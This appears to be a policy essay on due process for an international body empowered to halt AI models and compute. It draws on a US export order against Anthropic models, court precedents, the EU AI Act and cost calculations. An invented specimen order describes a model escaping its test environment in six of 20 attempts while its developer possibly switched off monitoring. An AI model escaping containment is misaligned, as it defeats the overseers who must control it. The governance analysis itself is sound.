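A court might have required an explanation. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington. It had built its product on Fable 5, and some of its developers worked in Canada. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* quotes its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under export law and asked the judge to set the order aside. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic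 Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims after the government withdrew the order. *Legion Legaltech v. United States* therefore produced no ruling on whether the letter was lawful or its reasons adequate.

The silence also encouraged people to suspect other motives. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, in a dispute over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* observed that some people therefore thought the government was singling the company out. It argued that Commerce could have ended the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat, the steps needed to remove it, and the likelihood that other models had the same weakness. That may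 be too hopeful, since people who distrust an agency can also distrust its reasons, but they would at least have had stated reasons to check.

In the Pentagon case, a California judge checked the government's reasons. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reports that the judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation". But a split appeals panel in Washington let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's models, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

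The comparison with a halt body has limits. One government stopped access to two finished models that belonged to a company under its own jurisdiction. No international body took part, and nobody shut down any chips. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so many customers had a substitute, but a general halt might leave them without one. Lutnick could sign the letter alone, whereas a council of states would have to agree on what its order meant.

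### What the order should contain

On 18 June four members of Congress sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), with 12 questions about the order. They asked about its legal basis, the technical evaluations and who had prepared them, whether other models had the same capability, when officials first raised their concerns, what would end the restriction, and who would decide. A halt body should give its reasons by answering most of these questions in the order itself.

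A halt order should start by naming the published criterion that the body believes the developer has met, or the residual clause if none fits, and quoting its exact wording. Anthropic later wrote that governments have no agreed standard for when a bypass of a model's safeguards calls for action. It proposed scoring each bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to discover. If a scale like this had existed on 12 June, the two sides could have argued about a score.

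Suppose that nine of a council's 15 members vote for a halt, five because they think the model can escape and four because they think it can design pathogens. The halt passes, but neither ground has a majority. If the order named only the first ground and the developer disproved it, the halt would depend on four members whose reason had not been disclosed. The council could vote on each ground separately and publish the results. It might accept a majority that disagrees on the grounds for the first few days, when any of several dangers could be real, but it should find one ground that most members support before it keeps a developer's hardware off for months.

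The body should then describe its evidence and how uncertain it is. In the earlier example, the criterion was escape from the test environment in more than one attempt out of ten. Three escapes in 20 attempts, or 15%, would be weak evidence of a breach, because a model whose true rate was exactly one in ten would escape at least three times in about a third of such tests. Six escapes would be much stronger evidence, because that model would escape six or more times in only about 1% of tests. The order should therefore give the number of attempts as well as the percentage. It should also disclose any disagreement between evaluators, because that may be where the developer has its best chance of correcting a mistake.

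A halt order must also explain why a narrower measure would fail. Lutnick's first letter treated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike, although the reported problem was with Fable 5's safeguards. The danger from Mythos 5 depended more on who could use it, and Anthropic already limited access to selected partners. Lutnick might have had a good reason to include Mythos 5, but he gave none. Two weeks later he let trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again while Fable 5 remained unavailable. If he had been required to consider the models separately, he might have noticed this option on the first evening.

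He would also have had to consider Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein warned that barring them from the models could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. A halt body should ask whether its order would lock out the people who could make the system safe.

A halt order must define its scope precisely enough for a technician to carry it out. Under export law, Commerce might have meant to control the models' weights (the numbers that make up a model), certain dangerous outputs, or all use of the models over the internet. Most users never receive the weights, so controlling the weights alone would not have affected them. Gizmodo quotes Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, who thought the letter so badly drafted that it might not restrict ordinary chatbot access. A company facing criminal penalties will probably choose the broadest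 reading, so a carelessly drafted order can stop far more than the officials intended.

An order to stop compute could be ambiguous in other ways. "Stop training" might mean that the run must end but the chips may stay on, or that the operator must cut their power. The developer will want to know whether it can save its latest work first, and both companies will need to know what happens to other customers in the same building. If the body leaves these questions open, a cautious operator may shut down the whole site, and a dishonest one may keep going and later claim to have misunderstood.

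A halt order should also state how long the halt will last and what conditions would end it. The operative sentence of Lutnick's letter begins "Until further notice" (reproduced in thezvi, *The Once And Future Fable #3*). Officials later told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once the government's security concerns had been addressed (Fortune 2026), but Anthropic could not test itself against that condition. It eventually trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government could have set a measurable target like this on the first evening, or at least within a day or two, and named who would measure it.

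If the body does not yet know what would make a system safe, it could say so and give a date by which it will set the conditions for lifting the halt. This helps the developer less than a real target would, but an invented target would be worse for everyone, because the developer might meet it at great expense and then learn that the halt would continue anyway.

Finally, the order should state how to contest it. Lutnick's letter told Anthropic to apply for a licence, but a company that does so is asking for permission under the finding against it, and may never get to argue that the finding is wrong. A halt order should give the developer a contact, a deadline and a hearing date. It should give the same to others harmed by the halt. Legion received no official letter and learned of the order when its software stopped working.

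### A specimen order

The following order is invented. It uses the escape criterion above and concerns one training run in a data centre with three halls.

> The Council issued Order 12 at 02:00 UTC on 14 May to Calder Models (developer) and Eastmere Hosting (operator). By 04:00 UTC today, Calder must stop the training run called Kestrel, and Eastmere must cut power to the chips in Halls B and C. Calder may save one copy of the model on site and must not move it. Customers in Hall A may continue. We find that Kestrel meets criterion 4 because it leaves its test environment, without instruction, in more than one in ten attempts. Two evaluators tested Kestrel 20 times on 13 May, and it left the environment six times. One evaluator believes that a faulty setting caused two of the six. We do not know how Kestrel would behave outside the test network. We also have unconfirmed intelligence from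 a member state that Calder switched off network monitoring in Hall B for part of the week of 4 May. We rejected the option of disconnecting both halls from the internet and letting training continue because, if monitoring was off, we cannot tell whether the disconnection would be complete. The run will finish in 30 hours, and a finished model is easy to copy. This order expires at 04:00 UTC on 17 May unless the Council confirms it. We will lift it sooner if Calder supplies complete monitoring logs for that week and Kestrel leaves the environment no more than twice in 60 new tests. Eastmere may power part of Hall C for those tests, under inspection. Calder, Eastmere, the host state and users who have lost an essential service may reply to the duty officer at any hour, and may speak at a hearing at 10:00 UTC on 15 May. An independent reviewer may see all the evidence. The Council adopted this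 order by 11 votes to three, and all 11 relied on criterion 4.

Calder can see from paragraph 3 that it should concentrate on the faulty setting. If that setting caused two of the escapes, only four remain, and a model with a true escape rate of one in ten would escape at least four times in about 13% of such tests. The Council might still consider this too dangerous to ignore with 30 hours left, but its case would be much weaker. These figures also assume that the 20 attempts were independent. If a single mistake affected all of them, the evaluators would have learned much less than they would from 20 independent attempts.

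The test for lifting the halt follows a similar logic. A model that escaped one time in ten would pass by luck about 5% of the time, while one that escaped one time in a hundred would pass about 98% of the time. A shorter test of 20 trials with no escapes allowed would be quicker, but the more dangerous model would pass it about 12% of the time.

The body might send Eastmere a shorter version. An operator needs to know what to switch off, for how long and how to object, but Calder's test results may be commercial secrets, and Eastmere might also rent chips to Calder's competitors. Eastmere should still get enough of the reasons to question the order's scope. For example, it might know that Hall C's cooling system also serves Hall A, and that cutting the power as ordered would damage equipment belonging to uninvolved customers.

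An order like this would take perhaps an hour or two to write if the body had a template, agreed criteria and evaluators who reported their results in a standard form. In the American case, officials negotiated for about a day before the letter arrived, and some of them could have spent part of that day drafting two pages of reasons. A halt body might have less time if it discovered the danger an hour before a run was due to finish. It could then issue paragraphs 1, 2 and 7 with a sentence on the evidence and send the rest by morning, but it should have decided on its reasons before issuing the order.

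If orders use standard wording, staff who have written a dozen of them might stop considering narrower measures and paste in the same explanation of why one would fail. Requiring that explanation to include at least one fact specific to the developer would be a useful check. In the specimen, that fact is the possible gap in Hall B's monitoring.

If the body discovers new evidence after it has acted, it should be able to add a new ground, provided that it dates the addition and gives the developer time to answer. But it should not be able to silently replace the old ground with the new one. If Calder shows that a faulty setting caused all the escapes, the body might have a good case for a new order about the monitoring, but the record should show that its first order was a mistake.

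### Giving the addressee the gist of secret evidence

Paragraph 4 of the specimen is a gist, a summary of secret evidence that leaves out whatever would endanger its source but is detailed enough to answer. Calder has to be able to use it to disprove the evidence, whereas the public summary that the body would publish with a halt is meant to tell people roughly what kind of evidence exists.

Suppose the full intelligence is that an engineer at Calder told a foreign service that she saw a colleague disable monitoring on 40 servers in Hall B on the night of 6 May. The body could disclose all of this or only part of it.

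| What the body tells Calder | How Calder could answer | Danger to the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence points to a breach of the treaty | It can only deny it | Very small |
| Calder's network monitoring was inadequate | It can describe its monitoring in general terms | Small |
| Calder switched off monitoring in Hall B for part of the week of 4 May | It can produce that week's logs or show that the gap was planned maintenance | Moderate, depending on how many people knew |
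| An employee saw a named colleague disable 40 servers on the night of 6 May | It can question the colleague and check each server | Severe, because few people were on shift |

The first two gists are too thin. The body can test a gist by giving it to an official who hasn't seen the secret file and asking for the best reply an innocent developer could make. If the official can write only "we deny this", the body needs to add detail. European courts apply a broadly similar test when governments rely on secret evidence against individuals. The missing details are usually what the developer supposedly did and roughly where and when. The developer can often reply without knowing the source's name or how the information reached the body.

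The third gist protects the engineer by naming a week instead of a night. If only two people knew about the gap, even that gist could expose her. The body could ask Calder for a month of logs from every site, which would hide the real question among many others. It could also send an inspector to read the logs directly. If the inspector found the gap, the body could rely on that finding, disclose it in full and leave the engineer out of the case. If the logs were complete, the body would learn that its intelligence might be wrong.

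Evidence about a model's behaviour is usually easier to share with its developer than evidence from an informant. The body may have to keep a method of bypassing safeguards from the public, but the developer already has the model and can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about. So Commerce had little to gain by leaving the details of its concern out of a confidential letter to Anthropic. The main exception is a test the body wants to reuse. The body could then show the developer the results and some sample tasks, and let an independent expert inspect the rest.

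Lutnick's letter alone gave about as little detail as the first row of the table. Anthropic learned more from its conversations with officials, enough to argue the same day that the demonstration was minor. But it was not certain which evidence had persuaded the government, and in its statement it could refer only to a report that it believed was the basis of the order. When the gist is given only orally, the addressee may answer the wrong accusation, and the two sides may later remember the conversation differently. The body should put the gist in the order or attach it, and keep a record of anything its staff add by telephone.

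How much a thin gist matters depends on the body's other evidence. In the specimen, the Council could ask whether it would have ordered the halt without paragraph 4. With six escapes it probably would have, so Calder could contest most of the case even if the gist were useless. With only four, the intelligence might have been decisive. Calder would then need the third gist in the table, because a hearing on the test results alone would miss the deciding point.

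The body may be unable to disclose more if the state that supplied the intelligence refuses. The treaty could require a state to agree on a usable gist when it hands over intelligence to support a halt. If the state refused, the body could use the intelligence to decide where to send inspectors, but could not rely mainly on it to keep a halt in force. This would keep governments from halting rivals' projects with secret accusations.

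Under this rule, the body might have to let a run resume even though some of its members had good reason to think it dangerous. This could happen if a true warning came from a source whom any usable gist would identify, and the inspectors found nothing because the developer had already altered its logs. The body could reduce the risk by ordering a short halt while the inspectors worked, but a developer should not have to stay shut down for months because of an accusation it has never had a real chance to answer.

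## Acting first and hearing afterwards

In the specimen order, Calder has to stop its training run 30 hours before it can speak at a hearing. Normally the hearing comes first, and a body that acts before it needs a good reason. Courts and legislatures have accepted such reasons for more than a century, in disputes over spoiled food, unsafe mines and failing banks. They have usually required that waiting be dangerous and that the person affected be able to recover most of the losses from a mistake afterwards. The second condition gets much less attention, although a halt on AI compute might well fail to meet it.

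### Forty-seven barrels of poultry

On 2 October 1906, health inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold-storage warehouse in Chicago, saying the meat had gone putrid. A city ordinance required them to seize and destroy such food at once. The warehouse company insisted that the poultry was wholesome and refused to hand it over. The inspectors then shut down the whole warehouse, which held about $2 million worth of other people's goods, and threatened to arrest anyone who moved anything in or out.

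The company went to court. It argued that the poultry would keep for three months in cold storage, so the city had plenty of time to hold a hearing first. It also said that a lawsuit afterwards would be useless, because the city would have destroyed the only evidence.

Justice Peckham rejected both arguments in the US Supreme Court's *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908). He wrote that someone would have to guard the barrels during a hearing, that the hearing might drag on, and that the guard might fail. He left it largely to the legislature to decide whether a hearing was needed before unfit food was destroyed.

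But the inspectors' opinion did not bind the owner. If he sued for the value of the poultry, the officials who had destroyed it would lose unless they convinced a jury that it was unfit. Peckham quoted a Massachusetts case in which a board of health had ordered a horse killed because it believed the animal had glanders, a contagious disease. The court there had said that a statute could leave officials to "proceed at their peril", and that the owner would get his hearing by suing them.

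A halt body might get the power to act first without this risk, because its legal immunity would probably prevent a developer from making its officials prove their case to a jury. A treaty that let the body skip the earlier hearing would need to replace the lawsuit with something similar, such as a tribunal where the body must justify the halt and can be ordered to pay compensation for a mistake.

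Peckham also said that the blockade of the whole warehouse seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". The remark was not binding, because the company's lawyer had dropped that complaint to get a ruling on the poultry. But a body that found one dangerous training run and closed the entire data centre to make the operator cooperate would be imposing much the same kind of blockade.

The company's point about lost evidence was a good one, but a halt body can deal with it more easily than Chicago could, because stopping a training run does not have to destroy anything. The order can require the developer to keep the model and its logs so that both sides can test them. If the body also wanted the developer to delete the model, it should hold a hearing first, because deletion would destroy evidence, as destroying the poultry would have.

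### Disability benefits and coal mines

American courts still use the test from the US Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him explaining why it thought his disability had ended. He disputed this by letter, but the government stopped the payments anyway. He could have had an oral hearing later, but the whole process took more than a year, and he wanted the hearing before he lost the money.

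The Court said that judges should weigh three factors:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure leads to a mistake, and how much an additional safeguard would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the additional safeguard.

Eldridge lost on all three factors. The benefits were not based on financial need, and the government would pay him everything it owed if he won later. Most cases were decided on medical reports, which doctors can easily submit in writing. Oral hearings for everyone would be expensive, partly because the government would have to keep paying people until their cases were decided.

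The two sides disagreed about how often the agency made mistakes. Their figures ranged from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of those that claimants had appealed at a late stage, and the Court gave neither figure much weight. A halt body would know much less about its own accuracy, since it might order only a handful of halts in a decade.

For a halt, the second factor depends on what the parties disagree about. Logs can mostly settle whether a model left its test environment six times in 20 attempts, and the developer can send them within an hour. But deciding whether an engineer switched off monitoring to hide something depends on her credibility, and the Court thought an oral hearing was worth more in disputes about credibility. The third factor would weigh more heavily than it did against Eldridge, because the main drawback of hearing a developer first is the danger during the delay, rather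 than the expense.

*Mathews* supports a warning and a short written exchange before most halts, even if the full hearing has to wait. Before Eldridge's benefits stopped, the agency had given him its reasons and a summary of its evidence, offered his representative access to the file, and let him reply. The Court rejected only his claim to an oral hearing in advance. The letter that took Fable 5 offline did not offer Anthropic this much.

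Mining law provides a closer comparison, because it lets officials shut down a working site. In 1972 a dam holding back coal waste collapsed near Buffalo Creek, West Virginia. The flood killed 124 people and left 4,000 homeless. Congress later required the Secretary of the Interior to immediately halt operations at all or part of a surface mine if an inspection found a violation that put the public in imminent danger or threatened significant, imminent harm to the environment.

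A district court blocked these orders. Inspectors had issued three against one company, an appeal body had overturned all three, and the company had lost a lot of money. The judge thought the criteria were too subjective. He also ruled that companies asking for temporary relief should get an answer within 24 hours, instead of the five days in the statute.

In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), the US Supreme Court reversed both rulings. It found the criteria specific enough because, for example, inspectors must ask whether a rational person would accept exposure to the danger for as long as it takes to fix the problem. The Court saw the three overturned orders as evidence that appeals worked, though it added that a pattern of abuse might change its answer. Nobody had shown that officials could meet the 24-hour limit.

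The mining company could also go straight to a court if the Secretary refused temporary relief from an order. It could ask for a formal hearing, for which federal law requires five days' written notice, a record of what is said and a written decision with findings of fact. The order expired after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing at or near the mine.

The rational-person question would work quite well for a halt. A panel could ask whether well-informed people would leave the model running, connected to their own systems, for as long as a hearing takes. The panel would then be judging the danger during the hearing, which is easy to confuse with the danger overall. A model that might help someone design a weapon next year could be extremely dangerous, but the body can probably spend a fortnight hearing from its developer before acting. It can't wait that long if the model is breaking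 into a bank's computers now.

However, a mine inspector can often see the cracks in a dam, while a halt panel may have only test results that its members interpret differently. Quoting an earlier case, the *Hodel* Court also limited its approval of later hearings to cases "where only property rights are concerned". A developer's losses are mostly of that kind, but patients may have much more at stake if their hospital loses its scanning software.

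### The night Banco Popular was sold

In June 2017, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with large failing banks, made an urgent cross-border decision to put the Spanish bank Banco Popular into resolution. Resolution is a procedure for selling or restructuring a bank without ordinary insolvency. The shareholders lost their entire investment, and the Board did not hear them first. This sequence of events comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 4 October 2024*.

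| Date in 2017 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23–24 May | The Board hires the accountants Deloitte to value the bank, and asks the bank for information |
| 3 June | The Board tells Spain's bank-restructuring fund to look for a buyer |
| 4–5 June | Two banks sign secrecy agreements and get access to Popular's data. Popular, which is losing deposits fast, asks for emergency cash twice in one day |
| 6 June | The European Central Bank finds that Popular is failing or likely to fail, and Popular's directors agree. Bids are due by midnight |
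| 7 June, 3.12 a.m. | Banco Santander, the only bidder, offers €1 |
| 7 June, later | The Board adopts the resolution and the European Commission endorses it |

The Board could move this fast because much of the work was already done. Six months earlier, it had written a plan for Popular's failure, and it found the possible buyers through a private sale that the bank itself had begun in April. The plan was only partly useful, because its preferred strategy was to make investors absorb the losses and keep the bank going, but the Board sold the bank instead.

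The Board also had poor information. Deloitte valued the bank at €1.3 billion in the best case and minus €8.2 billion in the worst, with a best estimate of minus €2 billion. EU law allows the Board to act on a provisional valuation like this one if there is no time for a full one.

Secrecy was the main argument against hearing the shareholders first. The preamble to the EU regulation on bank resolution explains that a bank may suffer simply because people learn that the authorities are examining it. Depositors who expect the authorities to step in have good reason to withdraw their money beforehand, so a hearing could itself cause the bank to fail. The Board could not realistically have asked all the shareholders of a listed company to keep quiet. Time was also very short, because the central bank had approved emergency cash only until 8 June.

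The Board was in contact with Popular's managers throughout, but not with the bank's owners. It had been asking the bank for information for two weeks, and the bank's directors reached the same conclusion as the central bank on the same day.

The shareholders' later hearing was about compensation. After a resolution, an independent valuer has to work out whether shareholders and creditors would have done better in ordinary insolvency. If so, a fund that banks pay into can make up the difference. The Board invited comments from Popular's former investors in 2018, and in March 2020 it decided to pay them nothing. The EU's General Court upheld that decision in November 2023, finding that they would not have done better in liquidation, according to the court's press release *Resolution of Banco Popular* (2023). Euronews (2023) reported that the judges also rejected complaints of bias and of an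 unfair hearing.

Investors challenged the resolution itself in separate cases. The issues in one, *Algebris (UK) Ltd, Anchorage Capital Group LLC v European Commission*, included the right to be heard and the right to property. In June 2022 the General Court dismissed this action and four others entirely (press release, *The actions seeking annulment of the resolution scheme*, 2022). Aeris Invest, a Luxembourg company that had owned shares in Popular, appealed, arguing among other things that the Board had given inadequate reasons and had infringed its right to property. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in October 2024, more than seven years after the sale.

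The Banco Popular case shows that an international body can take a drastic decision overnight, without a hearing, and have it upheld in court. Relying on this too heavily would be risky for a halt body. The bank was close to collapse, so the courts could compare what its shareholders received, which was nothing, with what they would have received in a liquidation, which was also nothing. A halted developer would usually have stayed in business without the halt. If the halt was a mistake, a fair comparison would be with a healthy business, and the compensation could be enormous.

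The case for surprising the company is stronger than it was in 2017, because a developer could use a warning to finish its run or copy the model, whereas Popular had as much reason as the Board to keep the discussions quiet. But users of the data centre cannot start anything like a bank run, so a few discreet calls to hospitals beforehand would probably do no harm unless somebody told the developer.

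Once Santander owned Popular, the shareholders could realistically hope only for money. Halted chips remain where they are, so a halt body could restore a developer's business if it lifted the halt soon enough. A hearing that took as long as the Popular hearing would come far too late.

### Ten working days, or a hearing afterwards

The EU now has a power that comes closer to a halt. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

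The Act contains few hearing rules of its own for these measures. Article 94 applies Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, a law on inspecting products such as toys and machinery, with any necessary adjustments. Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure, tell the company about it without delay, and explain how to challenge it. The company must have at least ten working days to give its views before the authority acts, unless urgency makes that impossible. In an urgent case, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

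This is a sensible basic rule, and a halt treaty could copy most of it. The urgency exception is fairly narrow as written, because it applies only when a prior hearing is impossible, not when it is merely inconvenient. If there is more time, the Commission's AI Office can also start a "structured dialogue" with the provider before making a request. The provider may then offer to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make that promise binding.

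If the Commission can safely wait 24 hours but not the full ten working days, Article 18 does not stop it from giving the provider those 24 hours, but does not clearly require it to. The later hearing has no deadline except "as soon as possible", which is looser than the five-day limit in American mining law. The AI Act requires the Commission to adopt detailed implementing rules for its evaluations of models and for proceedings that could end in a fine, but neither duty directly covers urgent restrictions, where a provider would most need a fixed timetable.

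Article 94 protects only providers. It includes no right to be heard for a hospital that depends on the model or a company that has built its product on it. The Commission's power is also narrower than a power to halt compute, because it concerns only models on the EU market. The Commission could order a provider to stop offering a model in Europe, but it could not shut down the chips that train the next one in Texas.

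Recalling a model also differs from recalling a toy. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within minutes. If the provider has published the weights, anyone may have downloaded them, and a recall will not reach those copies. For such a model, it is most urgent to act just before publication, because a two-week hearing that began the day after could change little.

### Comparing the cost of waiting with the cost of a mistake

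Ten working days is usually two weeks. Whether that is too long for a halt depends on what could go wrong in the meantime and how much harm an unnecessary halt would do. A simple calculation with invented figures shows how the two relate.

Suppose that a hearing takes *t* days and always reaches the right answer. If the body hears the developer first, any harm continues during the hearing. Call the expected harm per day *E*. Hearing first then costs

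*t* × *E*.

*E* already includes the chance that nothing is wrong. If there is a 50% chance that the model is causing $20 billion of harm a day, *E* is $10 billion.

If the body halts first, it does unnecessary damage only when the halt is a mistake. Let *q* be the chance of that, *l* the loss for each day of a mistaken halt, and *S* the cost of restarting, which includes lost work and customers who do not come back. Halting first then costs

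*q* × (*l* × *t* + *S*).

The calculation leaves out the cost of a justified halt because it assumes that such a halt lasts equally long whenever it starts, so the cost is the same on both sides.

In one example, *E* is $10 billion, *q* is 0.5, *l* is $2 billion and *S* is $20 billion. If the hearing takes 14 days, hearing the developer first costs $140 billion and halting first costs half of $48 billion, or $24 billion, so the body should clearly halt first. If it takes one day, hearing the developer first costs $10 billion and halting first costs $11 billion, so the body should hear the developer first, though the difference is small.

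Now suppose *E* is only $1 billion. Each day of hearing then costs $1 billion whether the body halts or hears first, but halting first adds half the restart cost. Hearing first is therefore $10 billion cheaper, however long the hearing takes.

In general, the longest hearing worth holding before a halt is *q* × *S* / (*E* − *q* × *l*), if *E* is larger than *q* × *l*. The table keeps the other figures the same.

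| Expected harm per day | Longest hearing worth holding first |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | Any length |
| $2 billion | 10 days |
| $5 billion | 2.5 days |
| $10 billion | About 27 hours |
| $50 billion | About 5 hours |

Even in the bottom row, there is time for a telephone call. This suggests that the body should first ask how short a useful hearing could be, and then whether even that would take too long. At $5 billion a day, a two-week hearing is much too slow, but a one-day hearing costs less than halting first. The calculation slightly overstates the case for short hearings because it assumes that they are as accurate as long ones. A developer with one day to reply would probably miss something that it would have found in two weeks.

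Weaker evidence of danger lowers *E* as well as raising *q*. Suppose that a real danger would cause $20 billion of harm a day. If the only available hearing takes two weeks, halting first is cheaper whenever the body sees at least a 15% chance that the danger is real. If it can hold a hearing in a day, the chance has to be above about 52%. A body with quick hearings should therefore need stronger evidence before it skips one. Without that incentive, it might never make its hearings quick.

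The figures could be misleading if the warning raised the harm per day, as it would if the developer rushed to finish its run. EU sanctions law lets governments freeze assets without warning for a similar reason. But the body could sometimes remove most of this risk with a smaller step, such as sending an inspector to watch the servers while it heard the developer.

#### Who decides how large the harm is

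The developer and the halt body would probably disagree most about *E*. Suppose both accept that the worst outcome would do $1 trillion of damage, but the body puts the chance of it at 1% a day and the developer puts it at 0.1%. *E* is then $10 billion by the body's estimate and $1 billion by the developer's. With a two-week hearing, the body should halt first if *E* is above about $1.7 billion, or a 0.17% chance a day. It should therefore halt at once if its own estimate is right, but hear the developer first if the developer's is.

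Nobody has enough experience of AI disasters to tell a daily risk of 1% from one of 0.1%. Even with access to Popular's accounts, Deloitte produced best and worst cases that were €9.5 billion apart. An estimate of *E* for a new kind of model would be much less certain. Officials who fear blame for a disaster will tend to choose a high figure, and a developer's staff will tend to choose a low one.

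The problem is worse with the largest risks. If someone thinks a model might kill everyone, and weights that outcome heavily enough, even a tiny probability makes *E* so large that holding a hearing first is never worthwhile. The same argument would support halting any model on the basis of a rumour, including one started by a competitor, so it doesn't help the body tell good alarms from bad ones. This is a difficulty for people who say that procedure has to give way when the stakes are that high.

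The calculation is more useful for showing where the two sides disagree. The body could be required to state how bad it thinks the outcome would be, how likely it is to happen during the hearing, and its evidence for each. The developer could then challenge the weaker figure. States could also agree in advance on broad classes of danger, with a maximum waiting time for each. A model already attacking a power grid might justify no prior hearing, while one that had failed a laboratory test might justify a day's wait. In an emergency, officials would then have to show which class the case belonged to, which is hard but much easier than putting a dollar figure on a catastrophe.

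### Losses that a later hearing cannot undo

A later hearing can stop the daily loss *l*, but the restart cost *S* has usually arisen before it starts. In the example, a mistaken halt with a hearing after one day costs $22 billion, of which $20 billion is *S*. An even faster hearing would save very little, and the developer might win easily but still avoid almost none of the loss.

The *Mathews* case shows how this happens on a small scale. The majority assumed that back payments would repair most of the harm if Eldridge won. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that after the payments stopped, the family lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession, and Eldridge, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed. Repaying the benefits in full would not restore any of that. The majority had said that a claim to a prior hearing rests on the idea that a later one cannot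 give full relief, but it thought disabled workers could usually find other support in the meantime.

Some losses from a halt would be easy to reverse. A developer that saved its work can continue the run from the same point, and it can be compensated for a week's lost revenue. A small company that runs out of cash would be harder to restore, because by the time it wins its challenge, its engineers may have found other jobs and its customers may have signed contracts with a competitor. If a hospital missed a tumour because its software was off, the patient may never make up for the delay in treatment.

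Compensation may make the body more careful, but it does not reduce the loss from a mistaken halt, which falls instead on whoever pays into the fund. It also does little for a company that goes bankrupt before the payment arrives. A quick advance payment, with the final amount decided at the hearing, would protect such a company better than full compensation three years later.

Making the halt easier to reverse would be better still. The body could let the developer save its work, keep the chips powered but idle, and leave other customers online. The treaty could also stop customers from cancelling contracts during the first few days. If such measures cut the restart cost in the example from $20 billion to $2 billion, halting before a one-day hearing would cost $2 billion, compared with $10 billion for holding the hearing first. The longest hearing worth holding before a halt would fall from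 27 hours to under three.

A body that makes its halts easy to undo gains more freedom to act quickly. This seems a fair exchange, because the developer gives up a hearing before the halt but can expect to get its business back if the body was wrong. A body that wants to issue orders without warning, when developers can never recover from them, is asking them to give up much more.

Keeping the model so that the halt can be reversed also keeps the danger. A saved copy of a model that can write computer viruses could be stolen during the halt, so the body would have to guard it. Peckham made a similar point about the poultry. But one encrypted copy is easier to guard than 47 barrels in a busy warehouse, and the inspectors could divide the key between the developer and the body so that neither could decrypt the copy alone.

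The body's lawyers would rightly reply that the harm from waiting may also be irreversible, which is the best reason for having a power to act first. If a developer is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, an hour's delay in stopping it could do permanent harm, whereas most developers would survive an hour's halt, so reversibility favours the halt. If both losses would be permanent, reversibility favours neither side, and the body has to compare their size on whatever evidence it has. In that case, it should at least telephone the developer and the affected hospitals before the order takes effect, unless the call would defeat the order.

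A treaty could make this a condition. The body could skip a prior hearing only if the danger could not wait for even a short one and the body chose the most reversible order that would remove the danger. It would have to hold the later hearing early enough that a developer who won could still resume its business. If some users faced irreparable harm, the body would have to exempt them or arrange a substitute before the halt began. The universal signature in Buterin's scheme would make exemptions impossible, so the substitute would have to exist already.

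Permanent measures would need a hearing first. Once the chips are off and inspectors control the site, the body can usually take a few weeks to decide whether to delete a model or destroy hardware. The most difficult exception is the use of force, which the If Anyone Builds It draft allows individual states as a last resort. The Council might later find that a state was wrong about what was inside a site, but by then the building could be destroyed and the people who worked there dead.

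## Review: who can correct a halt

If the officials who ordered a halt also held the later hearing, they would be judging their own decision, and they might find it hard to admit a mistake that had cost billions. Review lets someone independent judge the decision instead. This can be hard to arrange. Under UN sanctions against suspected terrorists, for example, no independent body at the UN could correct a mistaken asset freeze for years.

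### Kadi's twelve years

In October 2001 a committee of all 15 Security Council members added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list of people associated with Osama bin Laden and Al-Qaida. Every UN member state then had to freeze his assets, and the European Union did so within days. Nobody gave Kadi notice, a hearing or the evidence against him.

He sued in the EU courts. A lower court ruled against him in 2005 because it thought it had almost no power to question a Security Council decision. The Court of Justice disagreed in September 2008 and held that EU judges could review EU measures that carried out UN decisions (European Court of Justice press release, *The Court Annuls the Council Regulation*, 2008). Tridimas explains in *Terrorism and the ECJ* (2009) that, on the Court's reasoning, Security Council resolutions are binding in international law but cannot override the EU's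 own protection of fundamental rights. The Court therefore annulled the EU's regulation and left the UN list alone.

Kadi could not defend himself because the EU had told him nothing about the grounds for the freeze. But Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K's trial* recounts that the Court kept the freeze in force for three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. If a halt body had given no reasons but the danger might be real, a reviewer could similarly keep the chips off for a day and order the body to produce its reasons in that time.

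The UN committee then released a short summary of its reasons, and the EU passed it to Kadi. He replied, but the European Commission kept him on the EU list. The EU's General Court annulled that decision in 2010, partly because nobody had disclosed the evidence behind the summary. The Commission, the EU's Council of ministers and the United Kingdom appealed and lost in July 2013.

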